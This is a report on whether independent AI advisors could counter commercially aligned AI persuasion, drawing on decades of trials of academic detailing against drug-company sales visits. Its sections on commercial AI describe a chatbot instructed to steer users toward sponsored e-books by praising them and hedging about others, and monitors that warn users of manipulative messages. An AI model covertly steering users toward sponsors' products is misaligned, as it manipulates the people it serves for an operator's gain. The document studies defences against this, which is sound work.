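# Can independent AI advisors offset commercial AI persuasion?

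## Academic detailing and the idea of an independent AI advisor

Academic detailing is a way of teaching doctors about medicines. A trained visitor with no product to sell, usually a pharmacist, nurse or physician, meets prescribers one-on-one or in small groups to discuss the evidence on a common decision, such as when to give antibiotics. Both the name and the technique come from detailing, the drug industry's term for visits in which sales representatives promote products to doctors. In *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025) write that academic detailing can act as a "counterweight" to commercial sales strategies.

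Companies can now sell through AI systems that people consult for advice. A similar response would be for a government or non-profit to fund an AI advisor for people who also hear from the commercial one. It is an open question how much of a commercial AI's effect on people's choices such an advisor could undo, and medicine offers a close precedent. Drug companies had more money than anyone on the other side and already had access to doctors. Independent educators gained access by copying the companies' method, then tested their version in randomised trials.

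### The sales visit and its imitation

In the early 1980s American drug companies employed about 28,000 representatives, roughly one for every ten office-based doctors, and spent at least $5,000 per doctor per year on their visits. *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1990) reports these figures and describes the visits. Each took five to eight minutes and covered two products, or at most three, with the last mentioned on the way out. The representative asked what the doctor prescribed and why, acknowledged one or two advantages of the rival drug, and then repeated a few advantages of the company's own. The representative also gave the doctor free samples and small gifts bearing the product's name. Receptionists and nurses got gifts too, because they controlled access to the doctor.

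Drug representatives' friendly approach to doctors relied on a good deal of data. *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007), by a physician who studies drug marketing and a former representative, describes how companies bought prescription records that pharmacies had sold to data firms, matched them to doctors' names, ranked each doctor from one to ten by volume, and checked afterwards whether the prescriptions had changed. Representatives recorded personal details they noticed, such as family photographs or a tennis racquet, in a database. They gave sceptical doctors journal reprints. By 2005 there were 100,000 representatives in the United States.

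In a survey that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, about three quarters of doctors found the information from drug company representatives useful, but only 9% agreed that it was very accurate. This skepticism may protect doctors less than one would hope. Soumerai and Avorn cite earlier research on several drugs for which advertising and the scientific literature disagreed, which found that primary care doctors' views were closer to the advertising.

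In 1979, a US federal agency asked for proposals to improve prescribing. Jerry Avorn, then a physician recently out of training, recalls in *Academic Detailing* (2017) suspecting that the gap between evidence and practice came partly from drug companies being much better than universities at talking to doctors. Avorn (2008) later told a US Senate committee that the proposal was to use the companies' communication tools to teach doctors how drugs compare on efficacy, safety and cost. Avorn and Stephen Soumerai, a health researcher at Harvard, ran the project as a randomised trial, in which pharmacists in four states visited doctors as "un-sales reps". The doctors who received visits cut their use of three overprescribed types of drug by 14% compared with controls.

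The two wrote the method down in 1990, after interviewing and videotaping former representatives. Hartung, Hamer and colleagues (2012) summarize it in six elements in *A pilot study evaluating alternative approaches of academic detailing*, and the original examples show how practical these were.

- **A focused aim.** A programme picks one decision and says what to do instead. A campaign in Tennessee went after tetracycline for children, which can permanently discolour growing teeth, and offered safer antibiotics.
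- **Knowledge of the doctor's motives.** Some doctors prescribed drugs of marginal value while knowing the pharmacology perfectly well, because patients wanted a pill. More efficacy data would have been wasted on them. For patients with poor circulation in the legs, the team printed a leaflet on which the doctor could "prescribe" a walking programme.
- **Credibility.** The visitors came from a medical school, and 92% of the doctors whom the trial assigned to visits agreed to meet them.
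- **Two-way talk, including the other side's case.** Doctors at one hospital had accepted a marketing claim that the antibiotic tobramycin was easier on the kidneys than gentamicin. The educators raised the claim themselves and brought the studies that contradicted it.
- **Repetition.** Each visit carried only a few messages, and a second visit went with a doubling of the change in prescribing.
- **Short printed material.** Leaflets supported the conversation. Mailed on their own, they had shown little or no effect.

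The pharmacists studied a manual and then practised for about two days. During the practice, they watched a former representative pitch to Avorn, who played a hostile doctor, then an indifferent one, then a receptive one. Soumerai and Avorn meant to leave out any technique that was manipulative or served only to increase sales, and their educators earned no commission. The two men also expected computers to eventually handle some, but not all, of these conversations.

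Funding for academic detailing never came close to what drug companies spent on sales visits. Harvard Health's *Attention to detailing* (2006) describes a service that Avorn set up under contract to Pennsylvania, in which about ten nurses and pharmacists visited doctors.

### Commercially aligned AI

The counterpart of the sales representative is commercially aligned AI, a system that favours its operator's or a sponsor's products over the user's interest because someone trained it, instructed it or paid its operator to make it do so. Companies have a clear incentive to build such systems. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) uses Amazon's shopping agent as its example. The agent recommends products based on a customer's full purchase history, and Amazon does not tell customers how it weighs its own goods, its margins or its advertisers against the alternatives. Amazon therefore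 has a conflict of interest and an opportunity to act on it, though this does not establish that the agent steers anyone.

To show steering, one needs a comparison. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation or situation. The first term is the chance that the user is led to x, or picks it, when someone has intervened commercially in the system (π), and the second is the same chance without the intervention. If a chatbot recommends its owner's headphones but would have recommended them anyway, the influence is zero. Qiu and Mei also count outside sellers who doctor their product descriptions to mislead a model without its operator's help. An AI misled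 this way harms the user, but it is not commercially aligned in the sense used here, because the seller has manipulated it.

Commercial influence on an AI's answers can take three forms, which differ a great deal in how hard they are to answer.

The mildest form of commercial persuasion is a labelled advertisement beside an answer. Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the operators of the major assistants with paid advertising officially described their ads this way. ChatGPT, for example, puts labelled ads below its responses. If the operators follow these descriptions, the ads don't change the answer, and an independent advisor has little to correct.

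Commercial influence is harder to notice when a sponsored product is simply ranked first. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. Sponsored books appeared first in a row of suggestions, with their ordinary descriptions and no label. Everything on the screen was accurate, so an advisor would need its own access to the catalogue to correct the order.

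In another arm of the same experiment, the row of books looked identical, but the researchers had told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. It praised those books and hedged about the others. Ranking alone made little difference to what people chose, but persuasion made a very large difference, so most of the concern should be about persuasion. Operators can label persuasive answers, but in this experiment labels and a warning did not significantly weaken the effect. Such answers closely resemble a sales visit, in which a representative gives a doctor information and a pitch in the same pleasant conversation. The pitch is harder to separate out there than in a medical journal, where doctors can recognise an advertisement and skip it.

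### Counter-advisors and offset

A counter-advisor is an independent advisor, human or AI, whose task is to inform people who are also exposed to commercial persuasion. Avorn's pharmacists were counter-advisors, and an AI could serve as one in three ways.

An independent AI advisor could give a second opinion when the user asks for one. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, already runs such a service, AskCR, which answers questions using the organisation's own research. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Innovation Initiative*, AskCR launched in June 2024 and opened to all digital members a year later. It has no access to what a sales chatbot has told the user unless the user repeats it.

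A monitor, by contrast, watches the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built one from an ordinary language model. After each message from the first AI, this "warden" either sends the user a private note or sends nothing. It cannot block messages and has no access to the first AI's hidden reasoning. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) put their monitor in the web browser, where a cartoon dog can deliver a just-in-time warning, an alert shown when the software detects a manipulative message. They chose a model with public weights so that someone other than the chatbot's maker could run it, perhaps one day on the user's own device. Running it on the user's device would matter because a monitor has to read everything.

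Or the AI could search, compare and buy for the user, so that the user never meets the persuader. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project, a collaboration with Consumer Reports, is working on standards and tests for such agents. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* gives the example of a travel or shopping agent that would resist hidden kickbacks. Sellers would then aim their persuasion at the agent. Qiu and Mei cite evidence that shopping agents favour products in certain positions on a page, and that sellers can gain market share by rewording a product's description.

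What matters for all three is offset, the share of the persuader's effect that the counter-advisor removes:

offset = 1 − (shift with the counter-advisor ÷ shift without it)

Suppose 20% of shoppers would pick a certain kettle without promotion, and a sales chatbot raises that to 50%, a shift of 30 percentage points. Among shoppers who talk to both the chatbot and a counter-advisor, 35% pick the kettle, a shift of 15 points. The offset is then 1 − 15/30, or one half. An offset of zero means the counter-advisor had no effect, and a negative offset means it increased the shift. An offset above one means fewer shoppers picked the kettle than would have without promotion.

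The calculation needs three groups: one with no persuader, one with the persuader alone, and one with both the persuader and the advisor. Researchers often leave out the first group. In the kettle case, they would then know only that the share fell from 50% to 35%, a relative drop of 30%, which understates the offset.

Independent advice can help without offsetting commercial persuasion. Trials of academic detailing typically compare doctors who received visits with doctors who carried on as usual, and they show real gains, typically of a few percentage points. But some of the improvement may have come from correcting habits that sales representatives did not cause. Soumerai and Avorn say that only some misuse of drugs is related to the industry. These trials therefore show that doctors prescribe better after a visit, but not how much of the sales force's influence the visit undid.

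People's satisfaction with independent advice doesn't show that it changes their decisions. Hartung and colleagues ran a pilot in four rural clinics in Oregon, and about 90% of the clinicians who answered the survey were satisfied. The team asked whether they expected to change their prescribing but did not measure whether they did. AskCR has taken more than a million questions, according to Consumer Reports' *One Million AskCR Questions (and Counting)*. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the answers affected purchases. Most doctors also found drug representatives useful, so satisfaction doesn't distinguish independent advice from commercial persuasion.

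### Where the analogy may break

The biggest difference is that consumers have to seek out the independent advice themselves. Avorn's pharmacists visited doctors at their surgeries, and nearly every doctor agreed to see them. A consumer has to think of consulting a second AI before buying. People who don't suspect bias have no reason to do so, and in the persuasion arms of the book experiment fewer than one person in four reported noticing any. A second-opinion service is therefore limited by its take-up, the share of people offered independent advice who obtain it. If one shopper in ten consults the counter-advisor in the kettle example, and those shoppers are typical, the average shift falls only from 30 points to 28.5, an offset of 5% across all shoppers. A monitor avoids this problem once it is running, but somebody still has to install it or switch it on by default.

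Doctors are also trained to read evidence, and for many prescribing decisions the evidence favors one answer. An academic detailer can show a doctor two studies and expect the doctor to weigh them. Someone choosing health insurance may be unable to tell which of two fluent AIs is right, and when the choice is between novels, there may be no right answer. Researchers can still measure how far an independent advisor offsets commercial persuasion about novels, but it is harder to say that the reader benefited.

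One doctor prescribes for many patients, so a single successful visit changes many decisions, and programmes could use insurance records to find the heaviest prescribers. Most consumers buy for themselves or a household, so an AI advisor would have to be very cheap per conversation to be as cost-effective. Its conversations may well be that cheap.

It is also unclear how much of the original effect depended on having a person in the room. In the Oregon pilot, nearly all the clinicians said they would continue with the programme, but only 58% to 70% said the same about teleconferences or web modules. The numbers were small and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, those clinicians were turning down a human expert on a screen, and they would feel even less obliged to listen to an AI out of politeness. However, an AI can be available when the clinician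 is choosing a treatment, and the pharmacist had usually left by then.

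## Trials of academic detailing

The first randomised trial tested the visit separately from the printed material that went with it. Avorn and Soumerai (1983), in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, reported on 435 doctors. They used the records of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to choose doctors who prescribed moderate or large amounts of three kinds of overused drug: propoxyphene, a prescription painkiller; cephalexin, an expensive antibiotic; and vasodilators, which doctors gave in the hope of improving blood flow to the brain or legs.

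The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups. One group received nothing, another received printed material by post, and the third received the same material and the offer of two short visits from a pharmacist. The researchers counted the tablets and capsules each doctor prescribed through Medicaid in the nine months before and after the programme, according to *Predictors of physician prescribing change in an educational experiment* (1987). The 14% cut occurred among the doctors offered visits. Doctors who received only the printed material showed no such change.

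Soumerai and Avorn later checked whether some kinds of doctor responded better than others, and mostly found that they didn't. Age, specialty and board certification made no difference, and the heaviest prescribers cut back by the same proportion as moderate ones.

A cut of 14% sounds larger than the results of later trials, partly because researchers now usually report percentage points. If a doctor gave a drug to 20 of every 100 patients, a 14% cut would lower that to about 17, a drop of about 3 percentage points.

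Later research also found that print had little effect. *Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence* (Howie, Klar and colleagues, 2021) tested printed material about treating diabetes and found that doctors followed the guidelines no better afterwards. It is less clear that visits reliably work better than print. Rome and colleagues list three trials from Britain and Ireland in which the control group was also posted something to read, which was a set of guidelines on antidepressants in one trial and a report on the doctor's own prescribing in the other two. The visited doctors did not prescribe significantly differently from those who received only the posted material in any of the three trials.

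### Average effects

In 2007, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, a review of 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. The main analysis used 28 trials that had a yes-or-no outcome, a measurement from before the visits and a reasonably sound design. For each comparison, the reviewers calculated the difference between how often visited professionals and controls did what the programme recommended, adjusting for any difference before the visits. The median of the 34 resulting figures was 5.6 percentage points in favour of the visits, and the middle half ranged from 3.0 to 9.0.

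The 5.6-point figure covers every kind of professional practice, including screening tests. For prescribing alone, the median was 4.8 points, with an interquartile range of 3.0 to 6.5 across 17 comparisons. (Rome and colleagues give the prescribing figure correctly as 4.8 in their discussion, but as 5.6 in their introduction.) SUPPORT Summaries' *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2016), a digest of the same review for health officials, rates the certainty of the prescribing evidence as high.

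The newer review by Rome and colleagues, published in January 2025, starts where the Cochrane review stopped and covers 118 studies that appeared between April 2007 and the end of 2022. Their quality varied a lot. Only 38 were randomised trials, and 56 had no outside control group, only a comparison of prescribing before and after the detailing. Rome and colleagues therefore took their main results from the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias. Of these, 32 were randomised, and the reviewers had some concerns about 21 of those 32.

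The 36 studies measured 67 prescribing outcomes, of which 36 (54%) moved significantly in the intended direction. For 57 outcomes, the reviewers could also calculate the size of the change, measured as the percentage-point difference between visited doctors and controls. Changes in the intended direction counted as positive, whether that meant prescribing more of a drug or less. The median was 4.0 points, so in a typical case about one patient in 25 got a different prescription. The interquartile range was 0.3 to 11.3 points, so about a quarter of the outcomes barely moved or went the wrong way, and about a quarter improved by more than 11 points.

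Each median is the middle value of the changes reported in the studies. Rome and colleagues didn't pool the results because they judged the methods and reporting too varied. Pooling averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. That makes sense if the studies measured roughly the same thing, but these didn't. One programme promoted an injection that prevents bleeding after childbirth in Argentina and Uruguay, and another discouraged slow-release opioids for surgical patients in Melbourne. In the medians, a trial in six clinics counts as much as a trial in a hundred, and a trial with four outcomes can count four times. The medians fairly describe what researchers have found, but they don't predict what the next programme will achieve.

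The 2025 review also has a conflict of interest. Avorn co-wrote it, and its listed affiliations include Alosa Health, a non-profit that runs academic detailing programmes. Its methods were not registered in advance, and deciding which studies were sound enough to enter the median required judgement. However, the Cochrane team, which included neither Avorn nor Soumerai, had already found a slightly larger figure in an entirely different set of trials, so the conflict of interest probably doesn't explain the result.

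### Individual visits and combined programmes

Rome and colleagues compared the outcomes on seven programme characteristics, and two stood out. When visitors met prescribers individually, 20 of 29 outcomes (69%) improved significantly, compared with 16 of 38 (42%) for other formats. When a programme combined visits with another measure, such as computer alerts or reports on each doctor's own prescribing, 26 of 38 outcomes (68%) improved significantly, compared with 10 of 29 (34%) for visits alone.

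These comparisons can't establish that individual meetings or added measures make visits work better. Within each trial, researchers randomly chose which doctors got a visit, but trials were not randomly assigned to use individual meetings. A team that could afford individual meetings may also have had better visitors, an easier prescribing problem or more cooperative clinics. The "other formats" include programmes that used both individual and group meetings and some whose format was not reported.

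The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because whether an outcome counts as significant depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the effect. When the reviewers compared the size of the changes, the median was 6.8 points for individual meetings and 3.0 for other formats, and 5.4 for combined programmes and 1.6 for others, but chance could explain both gaps (p = 0.20 and 0.15). The difference between 69% and 42% only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047). Seven independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

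The finding on combined programmes (p = 0.007) is harder to attribute to chance. But the control group usually got neither the visit nor the extra measure, so the extra measure may explain the result. One trial, described in *The use of external change agents to promote quality improvement*, could separate the two effects. All 15 clinics of an American health plan received computer alerts about dangerous drug interactions, and seven of them also held group sessions with an academic detailer. Prescriptions of interacting drugs fell by about 15%, and the sessions added nothing to the effect of the alerts.

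Other evidence also gives little support to the two moderators. Cochrane found three trials that compared individual with group visits directly, and their results were mixed. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* reports that, among the trials in the Cochrane review, visits alone beat the control in 26 of 28 and combined programmes did so in 40 of 45, which is practically the same rate. Adding a prevention coordinator did look powerful in a trial described by SUPPORT Summaries. Practices that had both visits and a coordinator improved the care of patients at risk of heart disease by 39% more than practices with visits alone. This was only one trial, but it makes sense that a doctor changes more when someone else does part of the work.

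### Five contrasting trials

The largest effect on prescribing from visits alone comes from Nepal. In *Evaluation of Academic Detailing Programme on Childhood Diarrhoea Management*, Khanal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2013) studied 209 health workers in one district, most of them in small private pharmacies. International guidelines for simple diarrhoea recommend a rehydration solution and zinc, and the researchers counted a prescription as correct only if it contained both and nothing else. A pharmacist and a physician visited each worker in the intervention group four times over three months, for 10 to 20 minutes per visit. To measure the results, the team sent actors who brought a healthy child and said the child had diarrhoea.

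At the start, 8% of the visited workers and 6% of the controls prescribed correctly. Three months after the first follow-up, the figures were 70% and 19%. This effect of nearly 50 points is twelve times the median, for several reasons. Hardly anyone followed the guideline beforehand, which left plenty of room to improve. Zinc was new to the Nepalese market, and a national campaign was promoting it at the same time, which helped the controls too. The visitors also returned repeatedly to a single topic.

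The design also makes the effect look larger. The researchers visited the people with odd numbers on an alphabetical or official list, which isn't true randomisation. They had also told all participants to expect three visits from a simulated patient, so both groups knew they would be tested, but only the group the researchers visited had been hearing about diarrhoea for three months.

In Boston, Liebschutz and colleagues tried to improve long-term opioid prescribing by 53 primary care doctors. According to Rome and colleagues' summary, adherence to guidelines rose by 29 points more in the intervention group than among controls. Doctors in the intervention group each had only one session with an opioid expert, but they also had a nurse who managed the monitoring of their opioid patients. The only support the controls had was an electronic registry, which both groups used. The nurse may well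 have contributed more to the improvement than the session did. Early refills, a possible sign of misuse, did not change.

Trials on antibiotics have found smaller and more believable effects. Butler and colleagues gave British practices one seminar, online modules and data on antibiotic resistance among their own patients. Total antibiotic dispensing fell by 4.2% compared with practices that carried on as usual. In Norway, Gjelstad and colleagues sent trained family doctors to visit groups of their peers twice, with reports on each doctor's prescribing. The share of respiratory infections for which doctors prescribed an antibiotic fell by 2.8 percentage points.

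The Norwegian trial had an unusually good control group. Doctors in that group received similar visits about a different subject, risky drugs for older patients, so being visited and measured can't by itself explain the difference between the groups. Each group also served as the other's control, and the doctors visited about older patients reduced risky prescriptions by 1.6 points.

All of these were research projects. The best evidence on a routine service comes from Belgium, where the government funds Farmaka, an independent drug information centre that offers free visits to family doctors across the country. *The implementation of academic detailing and its effectiveness on appropriate prescribing* (Bruyndonckx, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2018) randomised 3,529 practices that Farmaka had visited before. Half were offered a 15- to 20-minute visit about pain relief for osteoarthritis, and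 half were not. The doctors didn't know about the trial, and the researchers measured the results from insurance records of patients aged 60 and over.

The visitors had four messages: try treatment without drugs first, then moderate doses of paracetamol, then ibuprofen or naproxen if the patient needs a stronger anti-inflammatory, and protect the stomach of anyone at risk. The researchers set one primary outcome for each message. Only the message about ibuprofen and naproxen had a clear effect in an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every practice in the group it was assigned to whether or not anyone visited it. The odds that a patient on an anti-inflammatory got one of these two drugs rose by 19%. The two drugs' share had been about 29%, so it rose by just under 4 percentage points, very close to the median in Rome's review.

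About a quarter of the practices in the intervention group never got their visit, mostly because nobody could arrange one. Leaving out these practices did not produce a consistent effect for the other messages, so the missed visits don't explain why those messages failed. Bruyndonckx and colleagues suggest that doctors accept advice to switch to a similar, safer drug more readily than advice to stop prescribing. Independent advice also has to be correct, and the paracetamol message may not have been. Experts were beginning to doubt that the drug does much for osteoarthritis, and the visitors themselves thought the material was out of date.

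The idea about switching is plausible but not well established. Norwegian doctors prescribed less of the anti-inflammatory diclofenac after being advised in short visits to use naproxen instead. But one of the British trials that used postal guidelines as its control failed, even though doctors in it also had only to switch from one class of antidepressant to another.

Rome and colleagues rated the Belgian trial at high risk of bias, so their median excludes the largest trial of academic detailing. Including it would probably have lowered the median, since one of its outcomes was near 4 points and three were near zero. A publicly funded AI advisor would resemble the Belgian service more than the Boston or Nepalese projects. It would cover many topics and have no nurse to follow up, and many of its users would already be making reasonable choices.

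### Persistence and patients' health

Most trials in the Cochrane review had short follow-up. The Belgian researchers stopped after six months, when the share of recommended drugs was already falling back in both groups. *Long Term Effectiveness on Prescribing of Two Multifaceted Educational Interventions* (Magrini, Formoso and colleagues, 2014) reports the longest follow-up, from a trial in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. The researchers randomised 115 groups of family doctors (1,737 doctors) and tracked their prescriptions for four years.

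Their more successful trial targeted barnidipine, a drug for high blood pressure, and prulifloxacin, an antibiotic. Both were newly approved "me-too" drugs, similar to products already on sale, and their use was rising fast. Half the groups attended a meeting about one drug and half about the other, so each half served as the other's control. A pharmacist led the meeting, presented a four-page summary of the evidence and showed the group its own prescribing figures. The pharmacists did not tell doctors what to prescribe, and their motto was "we give you all the information, you decide".

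Six months later, doctors assigned to the barnidipine meeting prescribed 9.8% less barnidipine than controls, and those assigned to the prulifloxacin meeting prescribed 11.1% less prulifloxacin. These figures include the doctors who didn't attend, more than a fifth of the total. Barnidipine prescribing was still rising in both groups, but more slowly among the doctors assigned to its meeting. After four years without a reminder, the gap between the groups had doubled for barnidipine and stayed about the same for prulifloxacin.

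Magrini and colleagues call the growing gap surprising. One possible explanation is that people take blood pressure tablets for years, so when a doctor starts fewer patients on a drug, the gap between that doctor's prescribing and other doctors' widens each year. Antibiotic courses are short, so their effect on prescribing figures doesn't accumulate. If this is right, the effect of independent advice lasts longest when the advice arrives before a habit has formed.

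The same team ran a companion trial with broader, 12-page packs on osteoporosis and enlarged prostate, and only one of its four primary outcomes improved at six months. Even so, more than 90% of doctors called the broad packs very or quite useful, compared with about three quarters for the packs on single drugs.

Other long follow-ups were less encouraging. In a group of Australian nursing homes that Rome and colleagues include, use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, was 7.5 points lower than in the control homes after six months and 6.0 points lower after 18. A 4.6-point reduction in antipsychotic use had disappeared by then. In *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018) describe an 18-month trial they ran in Lisbon because the long-term effects of visits were uncertain. The visited doctors' prescribing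 of the two targeted kinds of drug did not differ significantly from that of the controls, so the trial could not show how long an effect lasts.

Showing that patients end up healthier is harder still. According to SUPPORT Summaries, 12 of the trials in the Cochrane review reported patient outcomes, and the results were largely inconclusive, most likely because the trials were too small to detect a difference. If one patient in 25 gets a better drug, and the drug helps only some of those who get it, a trial needs very many patients to detect the benefit.

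Later trials haven't settled the matter. In Scotland, a programme in which pharmacists visited doctors and sought out patients with vascular disease raised the share who reached their cholesterol target by about 8 percentage points. In England, a large trial reduced risky combinations of painkillers and blood thinners by about 1 percentage point but did not improve patients' blood pressure or diabetes control. Cholesterol and blood pressure are only stand-ins for the heart attacks and strokes that patients care about. Rome and colleagues searched only up to December 2022, so their review leaves out any trial published since.

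### From better prescribing to offset

These trials don't measure how much academic detailing offsets marketing, because they had no comparison group of doctors free of marketing. Sales representatives could call on both the doctors who received academic detailing and the controls, and outcomes were usually measured from prescription data, which don't show which doctors had seen a representative. Khanal and colleagues note that they did not assess the influence of drug representatives.

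A trial can still put a lower limit on offset when it targets a promoted drug. Let r be the proportion by which visits reduce prescribing of the drug, and let m be the share of unvisited doctors' prescribing that marketing caused. The definition of offset then simplifies to

offset = r ÷ m

Suppose doctors give a promoted drug to 20% of patients and independent visits reduce that to 16%, so r is 0.2. If marketing caused half of the prescribing, the offset is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. If marketing caused only a tenth, the offset is 200%. The visits would then have removed twice what marketing had added, so they must also have corrected habits unrelated to marketing. Because the same fall of 4 percentage points fits both cases, we can learn little about offset from the median in the reviews.

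Marketing can't cause more than all of the prescribing, so m is at most 1 and the offset is at least r. This makes the Italian trial the most useful one here. Magrini and colleagues describe their work on single drugs as close to an "anti-marketing strategy", and me-too drugs with fast-growing sales are a reasonable place to look for the effects of promotion. If marketing raised barnidipine prescribing at all, the meetings offset at least about 10% of marketing's effect after six months and about 20% after four years. If marketing caused half of the prescribing, both figures double.

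These estimates are rough. The confidence interval for the six-month reduction in barnidipine runs from 2% to 18%, and the lower bound for prulifloxacin is close to zero. Magrini and colleagues did not measure sales visits, and a new drug can also spread because hospital specialists start patients on it or colleagues recommend it. Still, the estimates come from an ordinary health service, include doctors who did not attend the meetings, and concern a programme that held one meeting per drug. A sensible starting guess is that occasional independent advice offsets between a tenth and two fifths of the effect of sustained promotion.

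Many other trials hardly bear on whether academic detailing can offset commercial persuasion. Getting midwives to prevent bleeding after childbirth didn't require countering a sales campaign, and programmes that encouraged statins, vaccines or blood thinners presumably served the manufacturers' interests. These trials show that a trained visitor can change what doctors do, but not what happens when a better-funded campaign pushes the other way.

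Fortuna and colleagues came closer to that situation in 14 American practices, where they tried to reduce the use of heavily marketed sleeping pills. Rome and colleagues report that doctors who got computer alerts when prescribing and a 45-minute group session with an expert prescribed these drugs 26% less, as a share of prescriptions, than doctors under usual care. By the same reasoning as before, the combination offset at least a quarter of whatever the marketing had added. But a third group of practices got only the alerts and had similar results. This is more encouraging for an AI that monitors decisions and prompts people as they make them than for one that teaches only those who come to it.

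Trials may also overstate what a permanent programme would achieve. A drug company that loses a few sales in one region for six months has little reason to change its plans, but a permanent national service might lead it to send more representatives or shift its marketing towards patients and specialists. None of the trials described here tested whether companies would respond this way.

However, measuring one drug at a time could miss a benefit. If independent visits make doctors more sceptical of sales pitches in general, they will also weaken the promotion of drugs that the visitors didn't mention. In *Family physicians' perceptions of academic detailing*, about half of the interviewed doctors who used such a service said it had made them more critical of other sources, including journal articles and drug representatives. But these doctors had chosen to use the service, and some said it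 only reinforced a critical attitude they already had. To find out whether the scepticism is real, researchers would have to track how visited doctors prescribe promoted drugs that the programme doesn't cover.

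## What academic detailing costs and how many doctors it reaches

American drug companies spent $20.3 billion on marketing to health professionals in 2016, according to *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019). Free samples accounted for $13.5 billion, sales visits for $5.6 billion, and payments to doctors and hospitals, such as speaking fees and meals, for about $1 billion. The companies had more than 70,000 sales representatives, so they spent a little under $80,000 per representative on visits.

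After inflation, drug companies spent about as much on representatives' visits in 2016 as in 1997, while their spending on advertisements in medical journals fell from $744 million to $119 million. Schwartz and Woloshin cite a 2001 analysis that estimated a return of about $2 for every dollar spent on visits, and about $10 for new branded drugs. Those ratios are old, but a company that expects similar returns will keep sending representatives.

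Figures since 2016 are less complete. The Brussels Times' *Pharmaceutical companies invest heavily in partnerships with healthcare stakeholders in Belgium* reports that drug and device companies put €292.7 million into Belgian health professionals, institutions and patient groups in 2024. The total includes research collaborations, so only part of it was marketing.

### What a sales visit achieves

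Doctors who see a company's representatives prescribe more of its drugs. This doesn't prove that the visits work, because companies choose to visit the doctors they expect to respond. Marquardt and Ryan (2023) tried to separate the effect of the visits from this selection for eight new drugs in *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They combined data on prescriptions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, with federal records of the meals that companies buy for doctors. Representatives usually make their pitch over these meals, and the industry paid for 9.4 million of them in 2019.

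Some American teaching hospitals have strict rules on dealings with drug companies. Drug representatives visit a smaller share of the doctors who work at or near these hospitals. Marquardt and Ryan therefore used a doctor's distance from the nearest strict hospital as an instrument, which means they assume that distance affects prescribing only by changing the chance of a visit. Suppose doctors 40 kilometres from a strict hospital are 10 percentage points more likely to get a visit than doctors next to one, and 2 points more likely to prescribe the drug. Under that assumption, a visit raises the chance of prescribing by 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percentage points.

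For seven of the eight drugs, at least one visit in a year made doctors with no record of prescribing the drug 13 to 36 percentage points more likely to prescribe it. For the eighth, an osteoporosis drug, the increase was less than 4 points. Most of these doctors still prescribed the new drug to very few patients. The share of patients with the relevant condition who received it rose by less than 1 point for every drug.

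A year with visits added 0.4 points, which was a substantial gain for the manufacturer. Anoro Ellipta, an inhaler for chronic lung disease, was a new brand competing with many older treatments, and doctors who prescribed it gave it to only about 1.5% of their patients with the disease. The median of 4 points in trials of academic detailing is much larger, but it measures something different.

The assumption about distance could be wrong. A strict teaching hospital may also teach nearby doctors to be wary of new brands. The estimate would then include some of the effect of that wariness, making it larger than the true effect of the lack of visits.

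Marquardt and Ryan mainly wanted to know why representatives' visits work. The strongest responses came from doctors who already prescribed the drug a lot, including those who prescribed more of it than experts would for similar patients. If the visits had changed prescribing by informing doctors, the strongest responses should have come from doctors with little experience of the drug or a low opinion of it. Companies behaved as if they knew which doctors responded most. For most of the drugs, a doctor visited one year was more than 50 percentage points more likely to be visited the next year than a similar doctor who had not been visited.

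Marquardt and Ryan can't rule out that doctors learn something, and they cite earlier work in which sales visits reduced statin prescriptions to patients who shouldn't have had them. But if brand loyalty and goodwill explain much of the effect, correct facts will remove only part of it. This is a problem for any counter-advisor, and perhaps a bigger one for an AI, which can supply facts cheaply but can't build goodwill by taking doctors to lunch.

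### Four public programmes

Belgium's federal medicines agency copied the drug companies' sales visits by paying Farmaka to send visitors to doctors with independent evidence. According to the foreword to *Impact of academic detailing* (2010), a report from KCE, the country's health care research centre, the government reasoned that companies would not spend so much on personal visits unless the visits changed prescriptions.

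According to Maison médicale (2008), Farmaka at first had twelve visitors, each working a third or sometimes half of full time, the equivalent of four to six full-time staff for the whole country. The agency nearly doubled its yearly funding in 2009, and by the time of the trial on osteoarthritis in 2013 there were 17 visitors. Bruyndonckx and colleagues counted 4,598 family doctors in practices that Farmaka had visited at least once, or about 270 per visitor. Some of these practices had received 16 visits and others only one.

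Australia's NPS MedicineWise was much bigger. The government announced A$22 million to set it up in 1997 as an independent non-profit company. Its founding members included doctors' groups, consumers' groups and Medicines Australia, the drug manufacturers' association. Weekes, Blogg and colleagues (2018), who all worked there, describe its first 20 years in *NPS MedicineWise*. By 2018 the organisation had 300 staff and served more than 24,000 family doctors and 8,000 pharmacists a year. It also ran campaigns for the public and a telephone line on which pharmacists answered about 8,000 calls a year.

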